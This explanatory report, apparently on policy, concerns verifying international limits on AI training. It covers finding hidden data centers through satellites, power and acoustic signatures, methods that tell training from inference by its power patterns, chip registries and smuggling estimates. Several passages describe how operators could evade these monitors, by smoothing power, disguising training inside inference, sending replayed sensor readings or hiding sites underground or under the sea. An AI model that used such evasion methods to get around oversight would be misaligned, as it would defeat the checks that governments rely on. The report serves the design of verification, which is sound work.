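For smaller facilities, the candidates are ordinary buildings. About 3 percent of US commercial buildings have central chillers. At that rate, a country with a million commercial buildings would have 30,000 candidates. The same method, which flags 1 percent of innocent sites, would then raise 300 false alarms and 4 or 5 correct ones, so about 1.5 percent of its alarms would be correct. If the candidates were the 430,000 buildings with packaged air conditioning, the share would fall to 0.1 percent.

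Even these figures overstate how useful an alarm is. A method that can't distinguish a small data center from a hotel flags both at the same rate, so an alarm doesn't change the odds that a building is a data center rather than a hotel.

Electricity records can narrow the list of possible sites, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but it could not tell from the load alone that the customer was running AI, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories also run around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. A 0.1-megawatt data center would be one of millions of similar customers.

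Images and electricity records work better together because they fail for different reasons. A building that looks like a warehouse but draws 10 megawatts all night is worth inspecting. But the utility may not share its records if its own government is running the site, and those records don't cover electricity that the site generates itself.

### The limit in megawatts

What a satellite can detect depends on a site's power and cooling, and each megawatt supports more computing every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, the computing capacity possible within a 10-megawatt limit grows tenfold in about five years. Ten megawatts would support 50,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for the newest building at Google's Omaha site.

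Developers also keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computing needed falls about threefold a year. Together with the more efficient chips, this cuts the power needed by a factor of almost five a year. If both trends continued and the developer could get the latest chips, a model that takes a 100-megawatt site to train today could be matched in two years at a site of about 4 megawatts.

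A strict agreement would presumably slow the improvement of training methods. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes that they would then improve by 50 percent a year. At that rate, better methods alone would take almost six years to cut the computing needed tenfold, compared with about two years at the current pace. At either rate, an agreement that relied on finding large buildings would gradually become less effective.

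### Sites that someone is hiding

Rahman writes that companies or governments cannot hide data centers large enough to train the most advanced models, because these sites use too much power and land. Koopmanschap and Barten are less sure, partly because they worry about sites as small as 10 megawatts, while the largest now draw hundreds. Neither paper tests a search method on a site that somebody had tried to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten list this as one of the main gaps in their work.

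Aircraft can photograph a suspicious building from the side, capturing details about a centimeter across. But the photographs show only the outside, and a government can refuse to let the aircraft fly over.

An underground data center has no visible building, but its builders have to dig, supply it with electricity and remove the heat. If the halls for 10,000 H100-equivalents covered 2,000 square meters and were 5 meters high, builders would have to remove at least 10,000 cubic meters of rock, or 1,000 truckloads of 10 cubic meters each. Analysts can see spoil heaps and trucks in satellite images, but as Teague and colleagues point out, the work could pass for mining or civil construction. Satellites can also capture this evidence only during the digging, though analysts can find it later in archived images.

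Electricity and heat are longer-lasting clues. Rock absorbs very little of the heat. If the walls, floor and roof of those halls stayed 20°C warmer than the surrounding rock, after a year they would be passing about 6 watts per square meter into it. Over roughly 5,000 square meters, that is 30 kilowatts, or 0.3 percent of the 10 megawatts of heat the computers produce. Nearly all the rest has to come out in air or water, so analysts would look for fans, vapor or a warm discharge, as they do at Yongbyon.

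Sensors on the ground near a suspected data center can pick up vibration and noise from its fans and compressors, and electromagnetic signals from its computing equipment. These are far weaker than the waves from a bomb test, so the sensors must be close to the site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat the sensors as a way to check a suspected location rather than to search for one, and add that an operator could damp the vibrations.

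### What sensors can detect under the sea

Some researchers have suggested that a state could hide AI chips in sealed containers on the seabed, where seawater would cool them. Teague and colleagues asked whether sensors could find a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. Nobody has built anything close to that size underwater. A container that Microsoft tested off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 drew 240 kilowatts.

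Surface heat is a weak clue because moving water dilutes it. The study estimates the warming as

temperature rise = P ÷ (C × v × w × h)

where P is the heat released per second, C the heat needed to warm a cubic meter of water by one degree, v the speed of the current, w the width of the cluster and h the depth over which the water mixes. In almost still water, moving at 5 mm a second, 150 megawatts would warm a 300-meter-wide stretch by 0.7°C if the water mixed to a depth of 35 meters, and by 2.4°C if only the top 10 meters mixed. Natural variation is about 0.3 to 0.5°C even in relatively stable seas, so a satellite might detect that. Currents along open coasts are usually more than 30 times faster, which brings the warming below the natural variation.

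Scientists have used satellites to follow warm water up to 100 km from a nuclear power station in South Korea. But that station had a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts and released its warm water at one point on the surface. SatVu's newest satellite has much finer pixels than Landsat but is poorly suited to tracking warm water. To measure sea temperature accurately, a satellite compares two infrared wavelengths, near 11 and 12 micrometers, to correct for water vapor in the air. SatVu's camera works at shorter wavelengths, and the satellites that can make this comparison produce much coarser images.

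Sound travels better. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could pick up the hum from 5 to 20 km away. This estimate is rough because they put the uncertainty in the loudness at 15 decibels either way, which changes the range by a factor of ten in their basic formula.

A microphone with a range of 20 km would still have to be inside the host country's territorial sea, which extends 22 km from the coast. The US Navy can listen for submarines from much farther away because its system uses the deep layer of water that carries sound across oceans, but sound from shallow coastal water reaches that layer poorly.

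Even a clear recording would identify very little, because ships' generators, offshore platforms, wind farms and pumping stations all hum at the same frequencies. Analysts would have to show that the source stayed in one place and that nobody had declared an installation there. A small underwater vehicle with sonar could then image the containers, but the host would probably notice the vehicle, so the agreement would have to allow such surveys.

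Construction and maintenance are easier to see because they bring ships to the site. Teague and colleagues count about 60 cable-laying ships worldwide, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables that a large cluster needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has stopped doing so. Few shipyards can make large pressure-resistant hulls, so analysts could also watch them for unusual production. Neither method would help if the work ended before monitoring began, or if it looked like an ordinary commercial project.

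Repairs would keep attracting attention after that. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, work on 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour. Technicians fix many faults by hand, such as by cleaning or reconnecting optical cables. An operator could install spares instead, but Teague and colleagues expect this to cause long delays, and they think ships would probably still have to visit. They consider undersea sites a less likely problem for inspectors than underground sites or disguised factories. Those are easier to build and repair, though probably also easier to detect once they are running.

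### Rules that don't depend on finding large buildings

Developers can also train one model across many small sites, which makes searching for large ones less effective. The main proposals for dealing with this rely more on records, people and inspections than on sensors.

A treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. That is about a six-hundredth of the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think detection works well, so satellites could not enforce the rule. Its main benefit is that an unregistered cluster would itself be a violation, so inspectors who came across one would not have to prove what it was computing.

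MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a second limit, under which a cluster must also be registered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI says this nearly doubles the cost of evading the agreement and forces an evader to run five times as many sites. Rahman, also at MIRI, later put the extra cost for one size of training run at roughly 50 percent. Both estimates come from simulations, and the cost depends heavily on what the evader is trying to train.

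Rahman also rates how well several measures would work against training spread over many sites. The ratings are judgments, not test results.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Registration limit based on memory | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
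| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

A chip registry gets the best ratings because it covers small sites as well as large ones. Chips could also help verify their location by answering coded messages from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be no more than 300 km away. Most existing chips cannot do this securely.

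If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for chips made earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips if they cooperated, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The blog's author helped write the group's plan. In a comment on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the group's estimate that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without leaving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group says in the post that it is substantially uncertain about secret projects.

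Whistleblowers become more important as the number of sites grows, because each site needs people to install and repair its machines. If each worker had a 0.1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 10 percent with 100 workers and 63 percent with 1,000. Rahman points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. A bill that passed the US Senate would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rewards are less likely to reach people inside another government's secret program, although an Iraqi defector revealed the calutrons.

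Financial records have a similar weakness, because a government can pay for chips from a secret budget. A private company in a market economy would have trouble hiding hundreds of millions of dollars in chip purchases, even if it split them into small orders, because money-laundering investigators already look for that pattern.

An agreement can allow short-notice inspections of state facilities. A treaty that took effect in 2011 let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. Rahman thinks evidence from one small computing site could lead inspectors to the others in its network. Rahman recommends that inspectors visit several suspected sites at once, because the network could keep training if they closed only one.

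## What outside measurements say about the work inside a data center

Inspectors who find a data center still need to know whether its owner is training a forbidden model or doing something permitted, such as answering users' questions. Both can use the same chips and the same total power, which analysts estimate from the cooling equipment. But during a large training run, power use rises and falls in a rhythm that most other work lacks.

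### Why training makes the load pulse

Training proceeds in short rounds called iterations. Each chip uses its share of a batch of data to calculate how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results, and none can start the next round until the exchange ends. A chip draws close to full power while it calculates and far less while it waits. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks, reports that an H100's power draw falls by 80 percent within milliseconds.

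For 100,000 H100s at 700 watts each, that drop comes to 56 megawatts if all the chips pause together. If they paused at unrelated times, most of the fluctuations would cancel out. The total would vary by only roughly 0.2 megawatts, because the sum of independent fluctuations grows with the square root of the number of chips.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports measurements from a real training job. The power swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second). The team wanted to stabilize the power draw because swings that match the natural frequencies of a power station's turbines can damage the turbine shafts.

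Users' requests arrive at different times, so the power used for inference lacks the fixed rhythm of training. It tends to follow users' waking hours, although an operator can fill the quiet hours with other work. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for grid engineers, calls the load from AI training "highly variable," that from inference "moderately variable," and that from traditional data centers stable. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) likewise reports that inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training.

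### What grid operators have recorded

Some of these swings may already have shown up on the grid. In January, ERCOT (2026), which runs most of the Texas grid, listed oscillations linked to large electronic loads, including one at 23 hertz on its own network in 2024 and two on the network of Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, at 14.7 to 14.8 hertz and at 1 to 11 hertz. In April, *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) described the variation in such loads as persistent and repetitive, with patterns that can change over time.

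The cause of an oscillation is hard to identify from its frequency. Only the 1 to 11 hertz event overlaps with the range that Choukse and colleagues measured. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) says training can also produce faster fluctuations, at 5 to 30 hertz, during each high-power phase. But ESIG (2026), an association of grid engineers, warns that backup power equipment can also trigger oscillations.

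A much larger event revealed nothing about computing. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts of load in Dominion's area switched to backup power after a transmission line fault, according to Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026). The equipment was probably reacting to the voltage disturbance, regardless of what the computers were doing.

Half-hourly power records can't show individual training iterations, because each average covers about 1,800 of them at one second each. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* examined such records for 96 British data center sites and reported that they showed new chips starting up and power use rising during training runs. However, a rise lasting several weeks could be a training run or a new customer.

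Nvidia notes that sudden changes in a data center's load can cause voltage spikes or sags for other customers on the grid, so some of the signal travels beyond the site. Tracing it to one building would probably take meters at many points on the network. The local grid operator may have them, but a foreign inspector normally would not.

Heat is a poorer guide than electricity because the cooling system smooths out the pulses. A 56-megawatt swing lasting half a second would change the temperature of 1,000 tonnes of cooling water by less than 0.01°C. A thermal satellite image therefore cannot show these pulses.

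### Recognizing training from electrical measurements

Several experiments have tried to tell training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a sensor clamped around a chip's power cables. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of sensor. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a whole facility's power feed.

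| Study | Hardware | Work tested | Main result | Against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 9 Nvidia chip models, up to 8 chips at once | 162 workloads | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 chip | 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
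| Kimpson | One H200 chip | 23.4 hours of recordings, with one small AI model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility | Training and inference | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | 87% of the best-hidden runs detected within a day |

These methods can be less useful in practice than their accuracy suggests. Rahman and Tajdari's program had a false alarm rate of about 3 percent, so one check of 10,000 chips doing permitted work would raise about 300 false alarms. The operator also controls the software that reads the chips' sensors, and could send inspectors made-up or replayed readings.

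An inspector's own sensor avoids that last problem. Gargiulo and Kulp found training easiest to recognize when the chip updates the model's parameters, because memory speed limits this step and the chip's power briefly dips. The hardest disguise to detect mixed small updates into ordinary inference, but adding a rule that looks for the dip raised detection to at least 98 percent. All four disguises slowed training, by 28 to 69 percent.

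Kimpson instead taught a program only what the declared work looks like. The program flags anything else, so it doesn't need examples of cheating to learn from. An alarm means that the chip is doing undeclared work, which may not be training. The program raised no false alarms during the test's declared inference, but that lasted less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out a rate of six an hour.

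The recordings of declared work also have to be free of training. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that about 5 percent of the declared recordings used for calibration would exceed it. When training made up about 5 percent of those recordings, the threshold rose enough for the monitor to miss one kind of hidden training, and nothing alerted the inspector to the failure. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors watch the recordings being made and later test the monitor on work they know to be training.

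Kimpson and colleagues look for a rhythm of about one cycle per second in measurements of a whole building and follow it as it drifts. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, because averaging over a full second would cancel out a one-second cycle. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute windows, but it needed 93 percent more computing to train a small model equally well.

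These results depend on how realistic the simulation is. Its model of training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which says that measurements from next-generation data centers are not yet public. Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false alarm rate will be higher.

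### Smoothing and mixed work

Operators have good reasons to remove the pulses even if they have nothing to hide. Choukse and colleagues describe three methods: giving the chips filler calculations while they wait, setting a minimum power level for each chip, and storing energy in the racks. In a simulation based on their recorded training job, a high minimum power level increased energy use by 10.5 percent.

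Companies have already adopted some of these methods. Nvidia builds energy storage into its GB300 racks, according to the company's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that fills the dips in real training jobs. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that similar software completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power.

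The pulses therefore do badly on containment, one of the five tests for an unavoidable signature. Grid operators also want data centers to suppress their power swings, and ERCOT is discussing a limit, so a smooth load is not a sign that an operator is hiding anything.

Inspectors could get around batteries by placing a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which have to charge and discharge in the same rhythm as the training. Both options require access to the site, and neither would help much against filler calculations, which even out the chips' own power use.

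A meter on the building also measures only the total power used inside. Small training jobs that an agreement permits can produce pulses, and so can inference on large batches of stored data. Daily patterns are ambiguous too. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes AI data centers that can reduce their power use when demand on the grid peaks, so a dip in the evening may not mean that fewer people are using the model.

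Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less clear. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference. A sensor might detect the parameter updates, but an agreement that limits total training would also have to specify whether the attempts count as training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that future agreements may need to focus on inference, or on training that follows the first large run.

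### Checking a declaration from inside

Both that report and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* propose that the operator declare its work and inspectors check the declaration. The operator would keep a log of what its chips did. Inspectors would choose some entries, rerun the work in a data center that both sides trust, and compare the results. If 1 percent of the entries were false and a rerun always exposed a false one, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

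Inspectors would also have to show that the chips' unaccounted-for time was too little for a forbidden training run. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors could account for 95 percent of them, the rest would still equal 500 chips running all month.

A power meter alone can do little to show whether a machine is doing hidden work, because the energy a calculation needs varies with the data and the number format. Using measurements on A100 chips, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated that in the worst case a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of a machine's declared capacity (*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026). Rerunning the declared work and adding other strict checks reduced this to about 6 percent.

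Inspectors could also check network traffic, because chips training a model together have to exchange far more data than chips answering questions. If a model has 100 billion parameters and each takes up 2 bytes, one full set of updates is 200 gigabytes. A connection carrying 1 megabyte a second could deliver more than 150,000 words of text every second, but would need over two days to send the updates. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, for example, 128 chips and only slow ones to the outside. Developers are finding ways to train with less communication, so the limit would need a wide margin.

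The two reports judge these methods to be at very different stages.

| Method | What inspectors would need | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Entry to count chips and install cameras | Possible immediately |
| Interviews with staff | Access to the people who run the site | Possible with little preparation |
| Limits on outside connections | Physical access and monitoring, but no access to code | Likely to need only minor changes to existing technology |
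| Secure processor added to each chip | Permission to install it throughout the site | Less than two years to design and test one version, then installation |
| Rerunning declared work | Code, data and a jointly trusted data center | No jointly trusted data centers yet |
| Power sensors and network taps | Tamper-proof equipment close to the chips | Technical problems unsolved |

The estimate of less than two years dates from November 2024 and assumed someone would pursue the work. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant ways to read a chip's own sensors did not yet exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls classifying work from power use "likely difficult" against a determined government, but says temporary access to the operator's code might make it feasible. Kimpson's single-chip test supports a version of that idea, though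 nobody has shown it works across thousands of chips running many different models.

### Evidence that needs consent

Satellites and public records can help outsiders find a data center and estimate its power without the owner's permission. The experiments that distinguished training from inference on real hardware all used readings from the chips themselves or from sensors on their power cables. Like swipe sampling, these methods work only if inspectors can get inside.

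An operator may have legitimate reasons to refuse access. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 experiment by Maia and colleagues in which magnetic signals from a chip's power cable revealed the structure of the AI model running on the chip. A sensor installed to check for forbidden training could therefore expose trade secrets or military work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests analyzing the data confidentially and having both sides vet the equipment.

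The same report points out that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself. Other governments could then respond to a refusal without first proving what the chips had computed.

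## Comparing AI chips with bomb material

Nuclear inspectors spend much of their time checking quantities of material. Countries declare the uranium and plutonium they hold, and IAEA inspectors measure it, seal containers and check camera recordings. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the IAEA schedules routine inspections according to the type of plant and how much material it holds and processes, rather than waiting for something suspicious. Several researchers have proposed a similar system for AI chips that would rely less on finding data centers from outside.

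### The case for treating chips like uranium

The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and since the 1970s inspectors have checked which one countries are making. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, sees a similar problem in AI, where permitted and forbidden training use the same chips. Efficient training requires chips of the 14-nanometer generation or newer, which fewer than two dozen factories could make in 2023. Shavit proposes that governments monitor those factories and record every chip's owner in a directory. If chips disappeared between the factory and their final owner, the last recorded holder would be responsible.

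Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how well monitoring worked under nonproliferation treaties, limits on American and Russian weapons, and test bans. The strongest monitoring system for each type of agreement had no known major failures, but an earlier, weaker nonproliferation system repeatedly missed undeclared plants. This record could be missing failures, because nobody would know about a program that had stayed hidden. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be ones that governments had already managed with nuclear weapons. That preparation includes secure and private ways to inspect chips, which researchers are still developing.

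*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium." It argues that compute largely determines what an AI system can do, just as the quantity of bomb material influences the size of the explosion. But the quantity of material only loosely predicts that size. The Hiroshima bomb contained about ten times as much material as the Nagasaki bomb but produced a smaller explosion because its design was less efficient.

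Chip production is more concentrated than uranium production. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for the most advanced chips today. A secret factory would be more feasible if simpler chips were good enough, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied.

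### The case against

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn argue that governments cannot withhold any ingredient of AI as effectively as they can withhold plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers already move advanced chips to China, and export controls give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own. Better algorithms can also partly replace hardware. The value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. Horowitz and Kahn would rely instead on standards and bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization.

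Events have partly supported them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated chip speed, after official Nvidia exports paused. But replacing the leading suppliers is slow. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

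The blogger thedavidsj, who advised the US government on chip export controls, raises a different objection in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. Governments can control uranium without watching the people who use the electricity it generates. People use AI chips directly for many purposes, so strictly controlling the chips would intrude on many people and businesses.

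Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the proposed rules resemble American rules for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. An H100 costs about $40,000, so rules for such chips would not cover phones or laptops. This answers the worry about households better than the worry about businesses, because a company training a model would still have to prove what code it was running.

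The line between civilian and military nuclear work is less sharp than the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argued. As the Bulletin noted, power stations need neither bomb-grade uranium nor separated plutonium, but some research and naval reactors use highly enriched uranium, and La Hague separates plutonium from civilian fuel. Still, an inspector who measures uranium at 90 percent enrichment knows that it needs an explanation, while measuring a chip's composition gives an inspector no comparable information.

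*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and concluded that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, for example by showing which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The table compares bomb material and chips property by property. Its chip count comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months.

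| Property | Bomb material | Advanced AI chips | Which is easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production bottlenecks | Enrichment and reprocessing plants in many countries | One company makes nearly all advanced processors | Chips |
| Emissions | Radiation, and dust or gas with a telling isotope mix | Heat, noise and electrical signals while running | Bomb material |
| Quantity needed | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | Thousands of chips for months | Chips, for now |
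| Civilian use | Some reactor fuel and research | Most of what the chips do | Bomb material |
| Accounting | Countries declare it and inspectors measure it | Outsiders estimate it from sales | Bomb material |
| Lifetime | Thousands of years or more | Years, with newer chips soon far more efficient | Chips |
| Copying the product | Each bomb needs its own material | A copied model needs only storage space | Bomb material |

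Production bottlenecks help governments track new chips, but not find the millions already sold. Copying matters most once a dangerous model exists, because controlling chips can then no longer keep the model from spreading.

### What a chip leaves behind

A switched-off chip gives off nothing that identifies it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation but have no such way to detect chips. The contrast is weaker for highly enriched uranium than for plutonium, because a thin layer of lead blocks most of the uranium's gamma rays.

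Baker found no obvious counterpart in AI to environmental sampling. If an operator removed the AI chips from a hall before inspectors arrived, dust from the floor would not show what the chips had computed. Inspectors might still find heavy cables and cooling pipes, which would show that the hall had held powerful equipment, much as the electrical supply at Tarmiya did.

But unlike uranium, chips can keep records. Manufacturers can give each chip a permanent identification number. Shavit proposes that software built into each chip occasionally save a piece of the model from the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of the data and settings used in training, and inspectors would pick chips at random and check that the saved pieces could have come from the declared training. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that built-in security makes AI chips far more manageable than uranium.

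Those records exist only if the manufacturer has built in the necessary security and the owner has not defeated it. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the features that Shavit's system needs. Shavit also acknowledged that no method had yet been proved to catch a forged training record. thedavidsj spent months looking for a way to block only dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. Such a system may still be possible, but proponents have yet to demonstrate one at scale.

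### Copies and test explosions

Training a large model can take months and a building full of chips, but copying it takes very little time or hardware. An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second internet connection could send a 200-gigabyte model in 27 minutes, and the model's parameters would fit in the memory of three H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would not require the owner to register a cluster that small.

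A copy on three chips could serve only a few users at a time, so running millions of copies would still require large data centers. But a few copies might be enough for some kinds of misuse. Shavit concedes that people could copy a forbidden model undetectably once it was trained, and proposes controlling the training instead. Inspectors therefore have to act before training ends or make sure nobody takes the finished model away. By contrast, inspectors who find hidden plutonium late can still remove it.

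AI development also has no equivalent of a test explosion. The Soviet test of 1949 left debris that American chemists could date, but the last hour of a training run looks much like the hours before it. The developer can then test the model inside the same building. A country can build a bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the Hiroshima design, so the absence of an explosion never proved that a country had no bomb.

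A model's abilities are also hard to judge. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but have no equivalent way to measure AI capabilities. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that methods for examining a model's internal workings are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept. A limit on computing avoids this problem, because inspectors would only have to count chips and hours, but it works only as long as the amount of computing is a reasonable guide to what the model can do.

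### Counting the world's chips

No international inspectorate counts AI chips, so in *AI Chip Owners* Epoch AI estimates the total from published information, mainly the revenue that companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom report from chip sales. It then divides the chips among owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and news reports of large purchases. For most figures, it runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain numbers and reports the median.

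Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, because Epoch AI says Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are roughly a quarter of the world total. Of the 4.5 million not traced to a named company, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. Some of these other owners are smaller companies that are already known. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million H100-equivalents remain unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

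That limit is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that Epoch fixed an error in April 2026 in how it subtracted Oracle's chips. The error had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the amount unaccounted for.

Sales records also don't show when chips start running. Suppliers report revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not be running in a data center until months later. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, and Epoch AI's catalog of sites covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch has also used customs records to estimate that, since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

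Nuclear accounts do not balance exactly either, because some material sticks inside pipes, some leaves with the waste, and every measurement has an error. In a 1996 history of American plutonium production, the US Department of Energy reported an inventory difference of 2.8 tonnes, or 2.5 percent of the 111.4 tonnes it had acquired. That equals 350 significant quantities of 8 kg each. Accounts this uncertain could not rule out the theft of 8 kg, though the difference is not itself evidence of theft.

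A million H100-equivalents is about 5 percent of Epoch's total, twice the share of American plutonium that was unaccounted for. The comparison may make chips look harder to track than they are, because the department could measure its own material, while Epoch has no right to inspect anything. Cooperating governments could do better. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents missing, enough for three sites of 100,000 each.

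### Smuggled chips

Some chips go missing because smugglers take them to China in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but roughly a third of China's.

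The two largest alleged cases account for most of the capacity in Epoch's list of diverted or missing chips.

| Case | Evidence | H100-equivalents | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, a server maker | US prosecutors accuse employees of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips | About 141,000 | How many reached China; the indictment gives a specific figure only for $510 million worth |
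| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 | About 111,000 | Whether any of the missing processors went to China |

Epoch made one estimate from chips that left legitimate suppliers and another from the number of sellers in China and how much they sold. The results, about 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close, but they are not fully independent because Epoch used some of the same news reports and cases for both.

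Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible, a range based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had found 150,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, an 80 percent detection rate would imply a total of about 190,000, while a 10 percent rate would imply 1.5 million.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. But some shipments that would once have counted as smuggling may now be legal. The Institute for Progress reports that a US rule from January 2026 allows exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case.

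Governments and manufacturers have tried several ways to track chips after a sale. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert. A tracker can reveal the route of one shipment, but a smuggler who finds it can remove it. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed was more like a nuclear inventory check because it compared the equipment on site with import records. It revealed a large gap but not where the missing processors had gone. Chips that verify their own location could help, but most existing chips cannot do so securely.

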